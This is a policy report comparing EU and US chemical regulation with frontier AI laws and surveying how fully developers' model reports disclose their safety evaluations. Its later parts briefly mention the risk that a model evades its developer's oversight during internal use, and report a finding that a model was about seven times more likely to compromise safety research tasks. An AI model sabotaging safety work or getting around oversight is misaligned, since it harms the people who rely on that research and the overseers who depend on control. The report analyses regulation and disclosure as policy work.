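
| What the German reviewers counted | Met the requirements | Fell short | Undecided |
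|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dossiers, 1,000 tonnes and over, first screening | 1 of 1,814 | 58% | 42% |
| Single endpoints, 1,000 tonnes and over, after closer checks (average) | about a third | about a third | about a third |
| Single endpoints, 100 to 1,000 tonnes (average) | 45% | 24% | 31% |

BfR warned against concluding that all the criticised dossiers were incomplete, since firms have a duty to look for waivers and use them where they can. In the top band, between a third and about two thirds of endpoints met the requirements, depending on how many of the undecided ones were sound. Even if all of them were, a third of the endpoints for Europe's highest-volume chemicals lacked important data several years after the deadline. That is still far better than in America in 1998, when 7 per cent of high-volume chemicals had a full set of basic public data, although REACH asks for much more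 than the American list did.

The industry's main reply has been to review its own dossiers under a voluntary improvement plan run by Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association. Warmington (2025) reports in *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report* that lead registrants and firms that register alone have re-evaluated 5,833 full dossiers since 2019. In 2024 those two groups re-evaluated 949 dossiers and other members of joint registrations re-evaluated 1,565, for a total of 2,514. Firms have added or will add new information to about 73 per cent of that year's dossiers.

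These reviews number nearly a thousand a year, about three times as many as ECHA's own checks, so the programme is substantial. The programme's 73 per cent figure is harder to interpret. It combines new hazard data with better substance descriptions and revised risk information, so it does not show how many missing studies firms have supplied. It also suggests that most of the dossiers firms chose to reopen needed some correction, which supports the German findings more than it rebuts them.

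### What ECHA's own checks found

ECHA checks the content of dossiers under Article 41 of REACH. An overall check starts with the identity of the substance, because test results mean little if nobody knows what the laboratory tested. It then covers the hazard data and finally the firm's report on safe use. A targeted check covers only part of a dossier. *ECHA compliance checks on REACH dossiers* lists eight endpoints that the agency focuses on because they are the most useful for identifying substances of concern. They include cancer, reproduction and long-term harm to aquatic life.

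If ECHA finds a gap, it sends the firm a draft decision, and the firm has 30 days to comment. The firm can end the matter there by updating its dossier. Otherwise the draft goes to the national authorities, which may propose changes, and sometimes to a committee of member states. If that committee cannot agree unanimously, the European Commission decides. The final decision tells the firm what data to supply, and ECHA checks whether the data arrive.

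By the end of 2013, ECHA had to check 5 per cent of the registrations from the 2010 deadline. ECHA's *What does 5% mean?* gives the total as 19,772 registrations and the target as 989 checks. The agency completed 1,130 checks, 321 overall and 809 targeted. Its announcement, *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*, reports that 69 per cent of the dossiers checked were non-compliant.

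That figure does not describe dossiers in general. ECHA chose the targeted checks, and some of the overall checks, because of particular concerns, so random selection accounts for well under 30 per cent of the total. Choosing dossiers this way raises the failure rate, but a targeted check covers only part of a dossier and may miss gaps elsewhere, which lowers it. Some of the failures also concerned the identity of the substance and not a missing test. BfR noted that ECHA saw no need for more data in about a third of the dossiers it reviewed, and regarded this as agreeing with its own results. But ECHA counted dossiers, and BfR's third is an average over endpoints, so the two figures agree less closely than they appear to.

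Britain kept its own version of REACH after leaving the EU. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, has checked 44 per cent of the registrations it received for novel substances. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* lists 51 completed checks, of which 11 ended in a request for more data. This 22 per cent failure rate is hard to compare with the 69 per cent rate, because 40 of the 51 checks concerned substances below 10 tonnes a year, for which firms must provide the least data, and only one concerned a substance above 1,000 tonnes.

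In June 2019 the Commission and ECHA announced a plan to raise the minimum share of dossiers to check in each tonnage band from 5 to 20 per cent (ALTEX, 2019). By the end of 2023, ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21 per cent of full registrations (JD Supra, 2024). By the end of 2025, it had checked 16,100, or 23.5 per cent.

Joint registration accounts for much of these totals. ECHA's 301 checks in 2023 covered more than 1,750 registrations but only 274 substances. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) gives similar numbers for 2024, with 313 checks covering almost 2,000 registrations. Yet the running total rose by only about 500 that year. Some of the registrations were probably for substances ECHA had checked before, though rounding and withdrawn registrations may also explain part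 of the gap. By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 34 per cent of substances at 100 tonnes or more.

Firms usually supply the data once ECHA asks. In its first ten years of evaluation, ECHA concluded 1,442 evaluations, and 1,235 of them, or 86 per cent, ended with compliant information, according to its slides on the period. The checks also led the agency to flag 73 substances for classification as hazardous. But in June 2026 ECHA still named the availability and quality of data as problems in its fourth report on the operation of REACH, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). Firms were also slow to update their registrations.

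### How large a penalty would have to be

The "no data, no market" rule is much weaker after registration than at registration. A firm that leaves out a required study is usually told to supply it rather than punished. ECHA said in a statement reprinted by Chemycal, a news service on chemical rules, that it has no legal mandate to revoke market access on the basis of its compliance checks. If a firm does not supply the study, national authorities have to enforce the law. ECHA can withdraw a registration number if the identity of the substance remains unclear after a formal request, but it cannot do so because a reproduction study is missing.

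A simple calculation shows what this does to a firm's incentives. Let *S* be the cost of the study and *p* the chance that ECHA checks the dossier and finds the gap. A firm that gets caught must do the study after all and pay a penalty *F*. Doing the study at the start costs *S*. Skipping it costs *p*(*S* + *F*) on average. Skipping therefore pays if

*p*(*S* + *F*) < *S*,

and the penalty removes the advantage only if

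*F* ≥ *S*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If a study costs €500,000 and the chance of a check is 20 per cent, the penalty has to be at least 4*S*, or €2 million. With a 5 per cent chance, the legal minimum until 2020, it has to be at least 19*S*, or €9.5 million. If *F* is zero, skipping the study pays at any *p* below 100 per cent, because at worst the firm pays later for the study it should have bought at the start.

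The change from 5 to 20 per cent thus cut the necessary penalty by almost four fifths, but it did not create a penalty. It is also easy to overrate *p*, because the 23.5 per cent is a total that ECHA has built up since 2009, out of roughly 68,000 registrations. If checks cover about 2,000 registrations a year, each registration has around a 3 per cent chance of being checked in a given year, which adds up to 20 per cent only after some seven years. Delay also saves the firm money. If it can put off the study for seven years and earn 5 per cent a year on the cash, the study costs it only about 0.71*S* in today's money, and the necessary penalty at *p* = 20 per cent rises from 4*S* to 4.3*S*.

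The risk of a bad result makes skipping the study still more attractive. The firm has to count the chance *q* of a bad result and the loss *L* that would follow, in restrictions and lost sales. The expected cost of doing the study is then *S* + *qL*, which replaces *S* in the formula. If *qL* is as large as *S*, the penalty has to double. This matters most for the chemicals that most need testing.

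Other factors left out of this calculation make deterrence easier. ECHA looks for dossiers with many adaptations rather than choosing at random, so a firm that leaves out a lot of data faces a higher *p* than average. Members of a joint registration save only their share of the study's cost, so a smaller penalty on each is enough. Some firms also test because they fear bad publicity or lawsuits, or to protect their workers. For a substance with large sales, a few months off the market could cost more than 19*S*, so a credible threat of suspension would be enough without any fine. That threat depends on national authorities, which have to act on the gaps ECHA finds.

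The formula also assumes that the firm skips the study on purpose. Many of the German cases look more like mistakes, such as a test on the wrong material, or disagreements over read-across, the use of data on one substance to fill gaps for a similar one. A penalty of several million euros for losing a scientific argument would push firms to run animal studies where read-across would have been good enough. A sensible rule would reserve heavy penalties for firms that offer no real justification or ignore a final decision, and set lighter ones for honest disagreements. Telling these cases apart would take the same expert review that ECHA can give only to a minority of dossiers.

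Firms that never register escape compliance checks. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) cites a joint project in which inspectors from 29 countries carried out 2,603 controls. One in three of the substances they checked in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. The importers had submitted no dossier for ECHA to check, so catching them depends on customs officers and market inspectors.

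### The revision that did not come

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020, as part of a wider strategy on chemicals. Its aims included improving the compliance of registration dossiers, better identifying the most hazardous substances, and simplifying the procedures for restricting them. The Commission postponed its proposal several times. It finished a first version in September 2025, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected it on 26 September.

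On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the EU's environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that she said firms need legal certainty and predictability and that this was a bad time to reopen the law. It also describes growing pressure from member states, notably Germany, and from political parties. The chemical industry was facing high energy prices and foreign competition.

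Cefic and the German industry association welcomed the decision, and civil society groups opposed it. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, which counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society. By that count, industry had more access, but the count does not measure how much the meetings changed the outcome.

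The Commission now plans to amend only the annexes of REACH. It would do so through comitology, a procedure in which a committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft and the Parliament does not have to pass a new law. This route can still change a good deal, because the annexes list the required data. The Commission could, for example, ask for more data on substances in the low tonnage bands. It no longer appears to be considering a duty to register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, or changes to the registration procedure. A power for ECHA to withdraw registrations over missing studies presumably could not be added through the annexes, since the agency's powers are in the regulation's main articles.

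The Commission has also promised stronger enforcement against non-compliant products from outside the EU, and on 25 June the environment ministers were due to discuss how to close the compliance gap without a new law. A separate proposal from July 2025 covers ECHA's governance and funding. ECHA expects the proposal to make its scientific committees more sustainable, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, but the proposal does not change what data firms must provide.

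By 1 September the Commission had still not made clear which annex changes it would pursue, according to Lorusso's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026). One candidate is a safety margin to account for people's exposure to many chemicals at once, since REACH mostly assesses chemicals one at a time. In August the Commission's environment department highlighted research supporting such a margin. EU law does not yet require one, so Lorusso advises companies to keep watching the issue.

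## What frontier AI laws make developers test and report

Four questions show how REACH differs from TSCA: who must produce the evidence, what triggers that duty, who reads the result, and whether anyone can keep the product off the market. The same questions apply equally well to AI law. The 1976 TSCA required EPA to justify each demand for tests, while REACH requires firms to supply listed data before they may sell a chemical.

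Four binding laws govern frontier models or soon will. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most capable models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require yearly audits starting in 2028. All four laws require the developer to produce the evidence, but they differ on the other questions.

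### The European Union requires tests but does not list them

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which is the risk of significant harm across the EU, for example to public health or security, from the most powerful capabilities. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. The first extra duty listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* is to notify the Commission.

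Developers must also test their models. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires evaluations that use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The Commission does not first have to show that a particular model may be dangerous, whereas EPA had to show this for a chemical before it could require tests. But Article 55 does not specify which evaluations to run, whereas REACH specifies a 90-day repeated-dose study. European standards bodies may eventually write a technical standard that specifies them. Until then, developers can rely on a code of practice, and those that do not must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

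Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The signatory list on the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to this report. Meta is not on the list.

Under that chapter, a developer first writes a safety framework. For each serious risk the framework sets tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and at least one of them must be a level the model has not yet reached. Before release, the developer then has to:

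1. identify the risks, including four that the Code makes compulsory (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation);
2. run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including open-ended testing for behaviour nobody expected;
3. estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, for which a rating such as "moderate" is enough;
4. compare the result with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

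The four compulsory risks are the closest thing in AI law to REACH's list of endpoints. They determine what developers must test for, but each developer chooses its own tests and decides what counts as passing.

The developer puts the results in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the public gets at most a summary. The report must contain all evaluation results that bear on the risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples should give officials some of the raw data they need to judge the results themselves, unlike Eastman's summary of its rat study.

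The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months.

The AI Office has almost no time to act on a developer's report or framework before a model goes on sale. The report is due by the day of release, and a developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it files an interim one. A developer must approve its framework at least two weeks before release and then has five business days to share it, so the AI Office may see it only about a week ahead. By comparison, EPA had 90 days to review a new chemical, and ECHA normally has three weeks to check that a dossier is complete.

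The Commission's enforcement powers apply after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that it can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. TSCA was also lenient on existing products, but it set no date by which firms had to supply data on the 62,000 chemicals already in use.

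### California requires developers to publish their own plans

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the country. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

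The full duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the model, but the report can be purely descriptive, covering details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A start-up could therefore release a very capable model in California without publishing any safety results. REACH also requires less of small producers, but it defines them by how much of a substance they make. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford testing, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's model is.

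A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased models against theft. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

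SB 53 does not prescribe any test, and it sets no threshold of its own or minimum quality for an assessment. A developer must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could lawfully report that it used none. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them did so consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 made this practice mandatory without changing much of its content.

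Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A developer can reduce its legal risk by keeping its framework vague. A company that promises to run a particular biological-weapons test before every release risks a penalty whenever it skips one, while a company that promises only to consider suitable tests risks almost nothing. TSCA created a similar incentive, since firms could avoid trouble by not testing.

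Publicity limits this to some extent, because journalists, researchers and customers can compare companies' frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a weakening would at least be visible.

SB 53 does not require any official to read the frameworks or the reports on new models. The Office of Emergency Services must review only reports of safety incidents. The attorney general can sue over a missing or misleading document, but nobody can order a test, and nobody can stop a release because the evidence is weak.

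### New York and Illinois add a registration and an audit

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

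New York still goes further than California in several respects. It creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the large developers pay for the office. The office may consider new reporting requirements, including a duty to send it the frameworks. Section 8 of TSCA similarly lets EPA write regulations that make firms report what they know. New York's law has no counterpart to section 4 of TSCA, so the office cannot order a test.

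The act also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but need not contain anything about a model's safety, so the rule resembles "no data, no market" only in form. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

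Illinois has the same kind of statement and the same daily fine. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is otherwise close to California's law, but from 2028 it also makes large developers hire an independent outside auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the act on frameworks and reports. That section requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor can find that it skipped a test it had promised. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework promised the right tests. Within those limits, the audit is more thorough than the checks in chemical law, because ECHA checks only some of its registrations, whereas Illinois will have every large developer checked every year. In the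 earlier penalty formula, *p* is close to 1 for a broken promise, so even a modest fine could remove the gain from breaking it, but *p* is zero for a test the developer never promised.

### Which chemical law each one resembles

| Law | What sets off the duty | What the firm must produce | Who reads it | Who can refuse the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA (1976), new chemicals | Plan to make or import a new chemical | A notice with whatever test data it has | EPA, within 90 days | EPA, if it can justify an order or win an injunction |
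| REACH | One tonne a year | Listed data, or a reason for each gap | Software first, ECHA for a share | ECHA, if the dossier is incomplete on arrival |
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risk and sale in the EU | State-of-the-art evaluations of its own choosing | AI Office | The Commission, after release |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; over $500 million in revenue for the full duties | Its own framework and summaries of its own assessments | The public | Nobody |
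| New York | Same as California | Same, "in detail" | The public and a state office | Nobody, on safety grounds |
| Illinois | Same as California | Same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The public, the auditor and a state agency | Nobody, on safety grounds |

The European rules are closer to REACH. Whether a developer must test depends on the kind of model, and the regulator doesn't have to make a finding first. A developer that departs from the Code has to justify its own approach. The Commission also has stronger powers than ECHA, since it can order a recall.

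The lack of a fixed list of tests nonetheless moves part of the burden back to the regulator. The German reviewers of REACH dossiers could fault a dossier for lacking a reproduction study because the law required one. To fault a model report, the AI Office will often have to argue that a better evaluation existed and that the developer should have used it. The Code defines "best practice" as what the developers of such models accept as best, so the companies under supervision help to set the standard. But evaluations become obsolete quickly, and a fixed list from 2025 would now mostly test for abilities that every leading model has. The phrase "state of the art" lets the requirement rise without a new law, but it gives both sides more to argue about.

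California's law is closer to the TSCA of 1976. Under both, the government relies on the information firms already have. SB 53 is weaker on paper, because EPA could at least order a test or go to court to stop a new chemical, though doing so was difficult. SB 53 is better on disclosure, because its documents go straight to the public, whereas firms marked parts of most TSCA premanufacture notices confidential. It still lets developers redact trade secrets, as do the New York and Illinois laws. Those two laws also resemble TSCA on testing, though New York's power to demand more reports could move it some way towards REACH if the office uses it.

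### Models that stay inside the company

These laws are built largely around release, but a developer can use a model long before releasing it. Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January, uses it for six months to write software and help design its successor, and releases it in July.

In California the release report isn't due until July, because the law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Before then, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The law does not require a summary to name the model, and it gives the office no power to request the full assessment. New York and Illinois have similar rules, though New York's office must agree to any schedule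 other than every three months. From the disclosure statements in those two states, officials would know in January that the developer exists, but not that it has a new model.

These summaries still contain more information than EPA had about most old chemicals. The frameworks must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, so a developer that ignored the subject altogether would break the law.

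The European position is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the act regulates only models on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes a wider view of what that includes, also counting a model as on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the duties reach internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

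On these readings, the answer for the model in the example depends on its task. The duties probably apply from the start if the model runs part of a service that customers pay for. If it only runs experiments for the next model, the developer can argue that this is research, though the model may well do both kinds of work in the same week.

This creates a circular problem like the one EPA faced under section 4. The Commission's power to demand documents about a model appears to depend on whether the act covers that model, and the Commission may need the documents to find out. It may not even know that the model exists. The duty to notify could avoid this problem because it depends on computing power, which a developer knows before anyone has tested the model. But a developer that believes the research exclusion applies may decide that it has no duty to notify.

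The Code gives the AI Office some indirect warning about unreleased models. A developer's report on a released model must describe how the developer has used it to build or evaluate other models, and how versions over the next six months may differ. In its framework, the developer must also estimate when it expects its models to exceed the highest risk tier that any of them has reached. Officials could use this information to ask good questions early. But they would get it only from companies that already sell a model in the EU.

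### Washington has voluntary tests and three proposals

No federal statute requires developers to evaluate frontier models or report the results. In August 2026 the government introduced a voluntary review of models before release but did not publish its terms, so outsiders cannot tell which tests it involves, what happens after a bad result, or whether a company may release the model anyway. Reports of a White House accord with AI companies followed in the autumn. The Commerce Department has a centre that tests models, but there are doubts about its independence because the department's main job is to promote American business and the centre, which has no legal powers, can test only what companies choose to show it.

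The High Production Volume Challenge is the closest chemical precedent. It brought in promises of data far faster than compulsory test rules had, but it could not compel firms that refused. Its list of chemicals and basic set of endpoints were public, so auditors and campaigners could count the gaps in the data, which nobody can do for the August 2026 review.

Three proposals from members of Congress would give the government binding powers. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

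- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator that can block a model but has no standard to measure it against would have to make its case each time, much as EPA does.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is stricter than REACH and closer to the licensing of drugs and pesticides.
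- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI draft departs furthest from chemical law because officials would see the evidence as the company produced it and could learn of an unreleased model without waiting for a notice. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

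## How much evidence developers' model reports contain

The four AI laws let developers choose their own tests, so what outsiders learn depends on what developers write in their model reports, the closest equivalent in AI to REACH registration dossiers. With each major model, a developer usually publishes a report, often called a "system card" or "model card", that describes the evaluations it ran and the risks it found. The German reviewers of chemical dossiers could check each one against the law's list of required information, but researchers who study model reports have had to write their own list.

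*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading AI conference, gives the example of a developer that reports a 94 per cent refusal rate on HarmBench, a test made up of harmful requests. To check the figure, a reader needs the requests, the method for judging the answers, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. According to the paper, developers who make such claims typically withhold the requests, omit the raters' instructions and do not explain their pass mark.

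### Three reports against a checklist

The most detailed checklist concerns chemical and biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmarks in this field, where a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, published between April and June 2025. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

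STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, so the comparison counted 23. Each of 16 criteria was met, fully or in part, by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. The o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19.

The criteria that no developer met included giving an example question from the test and fully describing elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. The developers also did not state which results would have changed their conclusion about the risk.

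Two of the omissions affected what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published sources. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

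OpenAI's report on o3 included a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent, so the new model seemed no better. SecureBio, which helped to create the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they had to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but a note on how the format might affect the scores would have helped readers.

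The three reports Reed and colleagues chose were unusually detailed for their time, and some companies had published no report on their flagship model, so the typical 2025 report was probably less detailed. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a side-by-side comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, describes the cyberattack section of the card for Meta's Llama as having minimal details and no quantitative results.

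### What wider surveys found

Reports tend to describe a test better than the conditions under which it was run. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine kinds of information, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). These scores measure how much a report discloses, not the quality of the tests.

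Thirteen of the 20 reports came from developers and seven from outside evaluators. The published scores average about 0.8 for the developers' reports and 1.0 for the outside reports, a smaller difference than one might expect. All seven outside reports scored zero on selection and payment, where independence is most in question.

Disclosure does not seem to be improving steadily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects changes to the index, which rewrote many of the indicators, making it harder to score well, and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. But companies that appeared in both years also lost points, including Mistral (37), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14), and some had stopped disclosing information they used to share.

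Most of these indicators concern matters other than safety, such as training data and energy use. Wan and colleagues found that companies published many evaluation results but too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score could partly reflect memorized answers.

The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95, sell mainly to businesses. This fits the earlier point that firms produce information when their buyers ask for it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, reached a similar conclusion from 186 developers' release reports and from interviews. Developers said they often gave low priority to disclosing matters such as training data and labour unless customers or regulators wanted the information.

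Information is scarcest for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56 per cent), compared with 17 per cent of all entries. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party tests for 23.

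More testing lies behind the agents than these figures suggest, because the index left out results for the underlying model. A company that builds an agent on a well-tested model and publishes nothing further has a blank entry in the index. Such a company is in effect using read-across, as chemical firms do, by relying on the model's results to assess the agent. Leon Staufer, who led the index, argues that this is unsafe because important behaviour comes from the agent's planning, tools and memory. For most of these agents, the public has no results to judge whether the model's results apply to the agent.

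In *Evaluation Cards*, a larger but cruder survey, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks to see whether anyone could repeat the published tests. At least one basic setting (such as the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are) was missing for 96.5 per cent of the separate measurements. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of these settings on average and developers supplied none.

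Part of this gap may come from the database, which draws partly on leaderboards and can lose settings in the process. Most of the benchmarks measure general ability, so the survey is weak evidence about tests for weapons or cyberattacks. Its figures on duplication are more relevant to whether reported scores can be trusted. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 groups. In a broader count that compares only developers with third parties, such differences appeared in 7 per cent of cases.

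In 2026 Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public could not use. Simula found similar practices across the industry, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about competitors' scores and about test material that had leaked into training.

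Simula also criticised what the report emphasised. The UK's AI Safety Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and Anthropic reported this result under a reassuring headline. Simula saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The public got far more information here than from Eastman's summary of its rat study, but an official who reads only the headlines could still get the wrong impression.

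Readers cannot easily compare one report with the next. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that scores from its earlier reports are generally not comparable with new ones, because its graders, data and policies change. It retests some older models for comparison, but readers depend on which ones it chooses.

### One evaluation, item by item

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is among the more detailed recent reports. A card for the 5.2 models followed in November (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The 5.1 card devotes about 16 of its more than 200 pages to chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

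One of the tests that informed this decision came from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a measured score, and little explanation of what the score means. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Anthropic treats the test as an early sign of the ability to design biological sequences, which many ways of making a weapon would require.

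| What a reader would want to know | What Anthropic reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | One task with two scored parts; eight attempts per model | The number of sequences, and an example |
| Prompting effort | "Minimal prompting", a GPU, two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text a model processes) | The prompt itself, and any other approaches it tried |
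| Human baseline | 57 people tested since 2018, with two to three hours each | Whether they could use AI tools |
| Score that would have changed the decision | Two marks of "notable capability": an average above the 75th percentile of the humans, and one above the best human | How passing either mark would affect the decision |
| Who ran it | Anthropic ran the model and Dyno graded the answers | Any repeat of the test by an outsider |

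Mythos 5.1 passed the first mark on both parts, and one of its prediction attempts beat the best human and every earlier model. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the American labour market on this kind of task, but decided that it fell short of the threshold for new weapons because the company considers the test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator. Apparently no score on this test could have changed the decision by itself.

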